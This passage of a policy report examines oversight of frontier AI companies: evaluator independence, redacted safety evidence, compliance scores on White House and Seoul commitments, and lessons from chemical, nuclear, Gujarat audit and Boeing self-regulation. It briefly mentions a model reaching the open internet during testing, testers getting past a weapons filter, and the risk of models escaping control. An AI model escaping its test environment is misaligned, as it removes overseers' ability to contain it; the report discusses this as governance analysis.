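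The legal scholar Evelyn Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will produce meaningful oversight. The answer depends largely on who controls each stage of an evaluation:

- **Choosing the evaluator.** Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and says the company is in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators to have relevant expertise and to hold no equity in the company they assess. But it applies these criteria itself.
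- **Deciding what the evaluator sees.** Anthropic has begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", which should make it harder to hide a problem by answering only narrow questions. The access still depends on the company's consent.
- **Deciding what the public sees.** METR writes its own conclusions, but Anthropic can remove the evidence for them.
- **Acting on the findings.** An evaluator can publish criticism but has no power to stop a release or order a change.

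Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports many open questions across the field about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. One reader of METR's pilot study commented that an evaluator needs its relationship with a company more than the company needs the evaluation.

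METR's public criticism of Anthropic is a partial answer. Anthropic gave METR more access after the harsh review in May. If it had dropped METR instead, journalists and other evaluators would probably have noticed, and the company would have looked as if it had something to hide. But this restraint works best on a company that cares about its reputation for safety, and it doesn't apply to one that never invites evaluators in.

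### What secrecy protects

Companies give two main reasons for withholding safety evidence. Some details could help attackers, such as how testers got past a filter on questions about chemical weapons. Others are commercially sensitive, such as how a company trains its models or how much computing power it uses.

Anthropic's commercial reason for the redactions to METR's assessment was also partly a safety reason. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help rivals speed up. If they did, publishing them could intensify the race that Anthropic says it wants to slow.

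This argument has some force, but the best evidence that AI research is accelerating may be a detailed account of what is accelerating it, and a company may have more reason to hide that account than any other evidence. Anthropic faced this problem when it attributed a jump in its models' abilities to human researchers rather than AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic describing interviews with those researchers as its most direct evidence and also as the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". Outsiders would therefore have difficulty telling whether such an explanation was true or merely convenient.

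Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, accepts that some redactions are unavoidable but wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. She argues that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is too immature for an evaluator simply to certify that a company is safe. Published evidence would let rival companies learn from one another's methods and let scientists outside the industry help write standards. It would also expose evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to the companies that invite them.

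### Confidential disclosure to a regulator

A company could instead give the complete evidence to a public authority and publish a shorter version. Signatories of the 2024 Seoul commitments have already promised something similar. Belfield (2025) explains in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* that they promised public transparency unless it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. They also promised to share more detailed information with trusted actors, including their home governments, as appropriate. The companies largely decide what is appropriate, so this promise gives a regulator no right to demand information.

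A stronger system could have required Anthropic to send the regulator the private version of its August risk report, including the estimate just below two and the data behind it. Government specialists would have checked the calculation and questioned the staff who made it. Anthropic would no longer have had the final say over what stayed secret. The regulator could then have required it to tell the public that its estimate was very close to the threshold, without revealing any training method.

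Such a regulator would need skilled staff and strong security, because an office holding every leading developer's secrets would attract foreign spies. Companies might also do less testing if they had to hand over every alarming result. METR acknowledges this danger in a preliminary note, according to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, and suggests several levels of disclosure, with some information going to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. Requiring companies to run certain tests, as well as report the results, would reduce their incentive to avoid testing.

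Confidential disclosure would not achieve everything Cotra wants. Rival companies would learn little from evidence that only the regulator could see, and scientists would have to trust the regulator's judgement much as they now have to trust METR's. Officials might also keep embarrassing findings secret for political reasons. Redactions that expired after a year or two would help, since the details of a training method lose much of their commercial value once competitors have adopted newer methods. Faster progress should make such details go out of date sooner, but instructions that could help someone build a weapon would have to stay secret for much longer.

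## How far companies have kept their voluntary promises

Despite this limited visibility, researchers have measured a good deal about whether AI companies keep their safety promises, starting with the White House commitments of 2023.

### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored all sixteen companies that signed the commitments, including Apple, which signed in July 2024. The peer-reviewed study appeared in the proceedings of the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society.

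The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it did what the item described. Two researchers independently scored every company on every item. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

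The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 items, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than fifteen months to act, so the extra two months probably explain little of the gap.

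The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of the three items each. (One passage in the paper gives the average as 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and a top score of two-thirds, it cannot be higher than 21%.)

The study measures public evidence of conduct, so undisclosed practices score zero. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information, and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its weights. Some signatories also had little to protect, since several largely do not develop models and Meta was releasing the weights of its main models at the time. The 17% figure is therefore good evidence that outsiders could not check this promise, but weak evidence of how easily a thief could have stolen the weights.

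Other scores are probably too generous. Watermarking means marking AI-made images and sound so that people can recognise them. The average score for it was 92%, partly because companies that made no image or sound models got the points automatically. Without the four watermarking items, the overall average would fall to about 47%. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta earned the child-protection point for partnering with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

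Nobody scored the same companies before they signed, so the study cannot show how much the promises changed what the companies did. A company that was already testing its models in June 2023 earned the same points as one that started because of its promise. The White House accord of September 2026 is too recent to score. Hashim and colleagues report that the companies have until 31 December to hire their auditors.

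### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent conduct. For the summer edition, published in July, the institute collected evidence until 3 June on nine companies, using public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades.

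| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The highest grade in any area was Anthropic's B+ for information sharing. The companies did worst on "existential safety", which covers their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Six of the nine failed, and none scored above a D+.

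Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta improved, while four got lower grades. Some changes were small. OpenAI, for example, missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and one passage of the report still lists that as its grade. The institute also added two indicators, on major safety incidents and on military use, so a company's grade could fall because the Index had begun to count something the company was already doing.

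The experts concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

Most of the Index measures how safe the experts consider a company's practices rather than whether it kept its promises, so a company can get an F without having broken one. The grades may also understate the safety of Chinese companies. An earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted that China already regulates advanced AI and relies less on self-governance, which is much of what the Index rewards. The 2026 edition gave the experts a guide to Chinese law to reduce this problem.

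The publisher is also not neutral. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company could lose credit on that indicator simply because it disagrees with the institute. But the indicator is a small part of the Index, and the institute leaves the grading to the outside experts. In early December 2026, the institute's website still listed the summer edition of the Index as the latest.

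### The Seoul frameworks

The Seoul promise of May 2024 is easier to check because it required companies to publish a safety framework by the opening of the Paris summit on 10 February 2025. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), three of the sixteen original signatories had already published detailed policies. Four more companies signed later.

| Status | Original signatories | Later signatories |
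|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) | None |
| Published nothing | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (now Z.ai) | 01.AI, MiniMax |

The table is based on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which tracks the published documents. Twelve of the twenty signatories have published a framework. The AI Safety Index found that Mistral and Z.ai still had none in June 2026, about sixteen months after the deadline. xAI had only a draft in February 2025 and published its final framework that August, six months late. DeepSeek and Alibaba have no framework either, but they never signed the promise.

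Just after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025) judged the companies more strictly, on every part of the Seoul promise. It found that ten of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled all of it. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. Even the better frameworks had vague thresholds, and SaferAI's low scores for the documents later confirmed this weakness.

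The frameworks' contents vary a great deal, even on the thresholds and halting conditions central to the Seoul promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six of the twenty signatories have frameworks with all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. The first four are also the companies whose pause pledges the Index's experts consider weakened, in some cases before METR made its count.

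### Whether companies keep only the promises that pay

Critics say companies keep the promises that also serve their business and neglect those that only cost money. Some of the results on the White House commitments fit this claim well. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since a list of capabilities is also an advertisement. Only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

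But a low score can mean that a company is doing nothing or that it is not disclosing what it does. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether a company that kept the promise would normally want people to know. The last column of this table is a judgement on that question, not a finding of the study.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence | Would a company that does this usually make it public? |
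|---|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 of 16 | Yes, because it helps to sell the product |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 of 16 | Yes, because customers need to know the rules |
| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 | Sometimes |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 8 of 16 | Yes, because a reward works only if people know about it |
| Protect model weights | 5 of 16 | Often not, because details could help thieves |
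| Share non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 | Sometimes |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 of 16 | Yes, because it is good publicity |

The weak results on protecting model weights are hard to interpret, though they look like the critics' best evidence. A company would lose a great deal if someone stole its weights, so it has a business reason to protect them. If companies act in their financial interest, most of them should be keeping this promise, and many of the zero scores probably reflect secrecy about security measures.

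The lack of rewards for reporting flaws is better evidence of neglect. A reward scheme is pointless if kept secret, so the eight companies with no public evidence of one for their AI systems probably had none. However, such schemes are fairly cheap and help a company find faults in its own product, so the critics' explanation does not fully account for their absence either. Nor does it explain why no company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, which would cost little and make a company look good.

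Vague wording may explain some of these results. The White House text did not specify what would count as keeping a promise. Salesforce, for example, credited itself with rewarding people who find security flaws, but the researchers gave it no point because it did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems. If nobody defines or checks a promise, a company may neglect it even when keeping it would take little effort.

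The pause pledges are the strongest evidence for the critics. Pausing could burden a company more than any of the 30 White House items, and four leading developers have weakened their pledges to do it. Publishing a framework is a relatively small burden, and most Seoul signatories have done so. The more demanding promise has proved less durable, but this does not show why companies weakened it. They might have wanted to avoid the burden, or they might have believed, as Anthropic argued, that pausing alone would make the world less safe.

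### Whether membership and public scoring improve conduct

Supporters point out that all six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored at least 67% on the White House commitments, with Amazon and Meta the lowest. The members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership may well have helped, since the Forum publishes technical guidance partly meant to help companies keep their commitments.

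Forum membership also explains most of the gap in scores between earlier and later signatories. Six of the seven companies that signed in July 2023 had joined by the time they were scored. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the companies that signed that September. A company's score therefore seems to depend less on signing early than on being the kind of company that joins the Forum.

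Members may have scored higher because of what the Forum does or because of who joins it. Most are large developers that have safety staff and regularly publish long technical reports, which the scoring rewards. Membership also directly helped companies earn one item, on sharing information about risks, but a single item is worth only 3 percentage points and the gap is 34. The four founding members scored higher than Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024. Longer membership may improve conduct, or the most safety-conscious companies may have founded the Forum. Scores from before July 2023, when the Forum began, would help to separate the two explanations.

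Supporters also argue that public scoring itself improves conduct, and they can cite some encouraging cases. OpenAI published its full whistleblowing policy after the press revealed that it had been restricting what departing staff could say about it. In July 2025 it was the only company in the Index that had published its full policy, and by June 2026 Anthropic had also done so. Anthropic also keeps a public page that matches each commitment to what it has done, which Wang and colleagues recommend as a model for other companies.

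Press exposure of a specific bad practice is different from a grade, though, and a company may not follow a policy it publishes. The Index's experts found that OpenAI's record on whistleblowing did not match its policy. Wang and colleagues cite one study that found that an older index of technology and telecommunications companies gave campaigners clear and newsworthy information. That may lead companies to behave better, but only if the campaigners succeed.

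Grades in the Index mostly fell or stayed the same between December 2025 and July 2026, which suggests that scoring does not reliably improve companies' conduct. The evidence is not decisive, because the experts may expect more from companies as their models become more dangerous, and the companies might have done even worse without the Index.

Scoring can also change what companies disclose without changing what they do. In late 2025, the institute assessed how far companies had implemented the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. It rated xAI's framework as substantially implemented and found the extent of Meta's implementation unclear. In 2026, Meta answered the institute's survey and its rating rose to "substantially implemented", while xAI did not answer and its rating fell to "in progress". The companies' conduct may have changed in those months, but much of the difference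 could be due to their willingness to answer questions.

The Seoul frameworks are the best evidence that public pressure works. Seven of the original signatories published their first framework after promising to, and the public deadline made it easy to see which companies had not published one. Legal duties have since added to the pressure. The Index notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, so the more recent improvements may be due as much to the law as to public scoring.

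## What other industries show about when self-regulation works

Frontier AI companies have been making public safety promises for little more than three years, but older industries have much longer records. The American chemical and nuclear power industries are especially useful to compare, because each set up a common safety programme after a famous accident at one company damaged the reputation of the others. The nuclear programme appears to have worked much better.

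### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, and the share with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade group, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. It contained more than 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution and planning for emergencies.

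Under the programme, each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did in the programme's first decade.

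King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members reduced their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They then scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below their estimate of what was normal for its size and type. Without this adjustment, members would have looked bad because they tended to be large companies in dirtier parts of the industry.

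Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, and improved more slowly afterwards. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and progress sped up after 1990. But the faster progress came from companies outside the programme, and members improved no faster than before it began.

When King and Lenox used a stricter model that controls for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. However, that model relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress on toxic emissions, but only weak evidence that it slowed that progress. It does not measure other things the programme covered, such as worker safety.

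King and Lenox suggest that the programme acted as a "smoke screen". If outsiders cannot tell members apart, a dirty company can join to look like the clean ones and then has less reason to spend money on improving. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that companies can free ride, benefiting from the industry's better name while others do the work. AI safety frameworks could have the same effect, since a company with a vague framework can still say that it has one.

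#### What third-party certification changed

An industry spokesman responded to this research in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). He said that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. From 2005, every member needed certification from an outside auditor.

Third-party certification seems to have made little difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. An early draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) had reported a fall, which the published paper did not find. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, looked at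 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents either.

The trade group, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. But these figures cover only members, so they cannot show whether other companies did worse.

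One possible reason for the weak results is that the auditors certify a company's management system, and a company can have a well-organized system without polluting less. Another is that an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat directly studied the problem of lenient auditors. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a firm that the plant chose and paid. The state certified the auditors, could strike off any that filed false reports, and let a firm audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the necessary sampling and analysis at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

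*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment at 473 plants, run with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for a reformed system and left the rest under the usual one.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
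| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | Whatever the two agreed, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced |

The researchers also had engineers repeat some readings under the usual system, without telling the auditors. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors wanted plants to pass without looking suspiciously clean.

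Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the usual system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The reform cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at plants in the reformed group, so the improvement came from changing the auditors' incentives rather than from choosing more honest firms.

Average pollution also fell in the reformed group, by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This was a modest but clear drop, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. They had good reason to, because the regulator punished extreme violations severely. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

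Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay without checks, for example, might only have given auditors more money for the same invented readings.

AI companies choose their own auditors under the White House accord, much as plants did under Gujarat's usual system. A reform like Gujarat's would have an outside body assign the auditors, pay them from a common fund and repeat some of their tests. If that body repeated a random 20% of an auditor's tests, it would have about a 67% chance of rechecking at least one of five falsified results.

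Repeat tests would be harder to interpret for AI models than for chimneys. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar readings, but two honest teams may disagree about whether a model can help build a weapon because one wrote better prompts. Repeat checks would therefore work best on simpler questions, such as whether a company ran the tests it had promised. Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, whereas only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model for severe risks.

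### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the companies that owned American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the fullest account of INPO's early years, draws on well over a hundred interviews. Its title comes from a speech in which the head of Detroit Edison told other chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Another accident at any plant might have turned the public against all of them, and the country had other ways to make electricity.

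#### How peer inspection works

INPO's inspection teams include staff on loan from other plants. INPO scores each plant from 1 to 5. In early 2011 it was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites, run by 26 companies, every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

At an annual meeting, INPO's president would show the chief executives every company's latest scores, by name. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes an executive who called this "management by embarrassment". The companies with top scores received praise and a plaque, while those at the bottom had to sit through a frank discussion of their problems.

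INPO kept the embarrassment private. It originally sent its inspection reports to the whole industry, but inspectors softened their wording because chief executives worried about where the reports might end up. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and James Ellis, its chief executive at the time, said this had made discussions more candid. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to private peer review and the involvement of chief executives rather than to federal authority or costly penalties.

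Inspectors may write more honestly for a small audience, which complicates the case for having AI companies publish everything. But secrecy in the nuclear industry has limits. INPO gives some of its plant data to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), under an agreement described in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. The NRC also inspects the plants itself.

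#### Insurance and the regulator behind the institute

Embarrassment did not always work. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO found that managers were not enforcing proper standards, and a year later it again found serious problems. A stern letter and a private meeting with the company's chief executive did not solve them. INPO then assembled an industry panel, whose harsh criticism led the company's board to push its top managers into early retirement. Their successors carried out INPO's reforms, and safety improved.

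Taylor and Wolak present this as evidence of INPO's own power, but the NRC had already ordered the plant to shut down in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The board knew it had to satisfy a public regulator before it could earn money from the plant again. King and Lenox, who contrast INPO with Responsible Care, borrow Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

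Insurance gives the companies another reason to watch one another. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners share the cost of a large accident at any plant. Ellis lists insurance rates among the ways INPO holds its members to account. Devanney writes in *Why is INPO far more effective than...*, a blog post hostile to the NRC, that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

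#### How much credit INPO deserves

American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s. Unplanned shutdowns also became less common, especially at the plants that had been most prone to them, and the country had no other major reactor accident. INPO probably contributed a good deal to these improvements, but researchers cannot separate its effect from those of other changes. They had no group of similar plants outside INPO for comparison. The NRC also changed its oversight after the accident, larger companies took over many plants, and new pricing rules rewarded owners for keeping their reactors running.

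Even strong peer inspection may not justify reducing government inspection. In 2017 the Union of Concerned Scientists opposed replacing some of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's engineering inspections with plants' own assessments. It argued that the commission's inspectors look specifically for hidden faults and provide information that is hard to get elsewhere.

Price regulation also made INPO's job easier. When regulators set a plant's income according to its costs, the owner had little to gain by running it in unsafe conditions. Taylor and Wolak warn that this changed as more plants began to sell in competitive markets. A megawatt-hour of nuclear power cost about $15 to produce and normally sold for $50 to $60, but could sell for $3,000 during a shortage. A 1,000-megawatt plant that normally made about $40,000 an hour could then make almost $3 million an hour, so its owner had a strong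 reason to postpone a safety shutdown. An AI company that is about to release a better model than its rivals has a similar incentive.

### What public authorities add

Peach Bottom is a single case, but a study of American air pollution supports the same point about regulators. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had told the EPA that they would police their own compliance, and Short and Toffel examined which of these followed through.

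Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators closely watched both them and their competitors, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. One explanation is that a company that promises under threat may mainly want to escape the regulator's attention, while close surveillance keeps a company that promised sincerely from forgetting. Facilities with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement.

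These are statistical associations, not experimental results, and the facilities had to obey a detailed law whether or not they made a promise. They still suggest how to judge the White House pledges on AI. The companies made those pledges without facing a specific penalty for refusing, which is encouraging. But no federal authority routinely inspects the companies, and promises from those with the worst records deserve the least trust.

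#### Boeing and the 737 MAX

A public regulator does not help much if it depends on the company for information. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' employees help certify new aircraft. Under an arrangement that began in 2009, Boeing chose and supervised these employees, though they were supposed to represent the FAA. The FAA had only a few dozen staff overseeing a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people.

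The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017 with new software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development, and some FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not learn of the change. False sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

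A US House committee that investigated the crashes reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software misfired in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic. Some of the employees who represented the FAA knew this but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had experienced undue pressure. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the employees who represent it and banned companies from interfering with their work.

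The FAA had already relied on manufacturers' staff for decades, and American airlines went from February 2009 to April 2018 without a passenger dying in an accident, so the case does not show that delegation always fails. But here the people checking the aircraft worked for managers who wanted it approved on time, and the regulator knew too little to notice what they had left out. Employees who test frontier models for the companies that built them face the same conflict, and they have no formal duty to a public authority like the one Boeing's representatives had.

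### The conditions for success

King, one of the researchers who studied Responsible Care, suggests in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes have three things in common: pressure from regulators or campaigners, impartial checks, and a forum where members can discuss and change the rules. AI companies already have such a forum in the Frontier Model Forum. The other cases suggest a somewhat longer list.

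| Condition | Other industries | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Each company suffers from the others' accidents | True of nuclear operators, who also share the insurance cost, and of chemical companies | Partly true. An accident could bring stricter rules for all, but customers could also move to a rival |
| Checkers do not depend on the company they check | True of INPO's inspectors and Gujarat's reformed audits; untrue at Boeing | Mostly untrue. Companies choose the evaluators and control their access |
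| Outsiders or peers can measure results | True of reactor shutdowns and factory emissions | True of some misuse filters, but much less so of a model's most dangerous abilities |
| An authority can impose a serious penalty | The NRC can close a plant, and Gujarat's regulator could cut off its electricity | The accord has no penalty; state and European laws supply some |
| Cutting corners brings little profit | True of nuclear plants under price regulation | Untrue when being first to release a better model wins customers |
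| Chief executives answer for safety | INPO shows them one another's scores | Partly true. They signed the accord but have no common grading system |

No single condition was enough to make self-regulation work. Chemical companies shared a reputation, but they could try to improve it without reducing their emissions. Self-regulation failed at Boeing even though its regulator had the power to ground its aircraft. The industries also differed in many ways, so a few famous cases can't show how much each condition matters. Still, frontier AI fully meets none of the six conditions, which makes it a poor candidate for voluntary rules alone.

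AI companies could change some of this without a new law. They could pay into a common fund and let an outside body assign their auditors. Their planned standards authority could give every member a safety score and present the scores to all the chief executives together. The companies could also agree to share the cost of a serious accident, which would give each a financial reason to object to a careless rival. On their own, they could do much less about the profit from being first or the lack of an authority that can stop a release.

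### Where the comparison breaks down

Frontier AI has far fewer companies than these older industries, which should make agreement easier. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission considered whether oil companies could copy INPO. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that the nuclear industry's small number of companies and sites was one of the differences that would make copying INPO harder for oil companies. AI has this advantage over oil, since the White House accord has only six signatories.

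But those six companies are closer rivals than nuclear operators were when they founded INPO. Most electric utilities then served separate regions, so an engineer from one could inspect another's plant without learning anything that would help their employer take its customers. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic might learn training methods worth billions of dollars. A similar inspection program for AI companies would therefore probably need independent inspectors, or strict limits on what visiting staff could see and where they could work afterwards.

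Sharing incident reports would be easier to copy, because it need not reveal how a company trains its models. INPO's members must file an initial record of the most urgent events within six business days of discovering them. INPO can then issue recommendations that every plant must follow. A similar system might have let the other AI companies correct their test settings as soon as one company found that a model had reached the open internet.

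AI also changes much faster than the older technologies. A reactor may run for 60 years with the same basic design, so an inspection every two years can track whether its operators are improving. In two years, an AI company may release several generations of models and rewrite its safety framework more than once. Inspectors would have to be present almost continuously and revise their tests as often as companies revise their models.

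Safety is harder to measure in AI than in nuclear power. A hundred reactors provide a hundred reactor-years of data every year, enough to reveal a trend in unplanned shutdowns long before another meltdown. AI companies can count how often attackers get past a filter, but they have no equally good measure of how close a model is to escaping their control. A record without catastrophes is also weak evidence of safety when the models in use a year ago were much less capable. King and Lenox could expose the weakness of Responsible Care only because the government had required every sizeable factory to report the same emissions in the same way, whether or not it belonged to the programme.

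The nuclear industry also reformed itself under unusual pressure. The accident at Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths, but it destroyed a reactor worth hundreds of millions of dollars and showed every other owner what a similar failure would cost. The AI incidents of 2026 likewise caused little direct harm and helped produce pauses, an accord and plans for a standards body. But they have not cost any AI company nearly as much relative to its size, so AI companies have less reason to insist on inspecting one another.

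## Whether laws built on company frameworks repair the weaknesses

Nuclear operators took peer inspection seriously partly because a public regulator could close their plants. Three laws now put some public authority behind AI companies' safety frameworks: California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the European Union's AI Act with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Each law requires companies to have a framework but lets them decide most of its content. The laws therefore do more to help regulators see what companies are doing than to improve the companies' danger thresholds. Only the EU's penalties are large enough to change a company's incentives much.

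### What the three laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), by the law firm DLA Piper, predicted that it would be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside assessors, protect their model weights and manage the risks of internal deployment. Developers with revenue of $500 million or less have lighter duties. They must publish a short factual report on each new frontier model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

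New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, Morrison Foerster considers the required frameworks identical to California's, but the wording differs slightly. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's wording may give its officials better grounds for rejecting an empty document.

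New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the law. The large developers fund the office, which can write rules and require further reports. California has no equivalent office.

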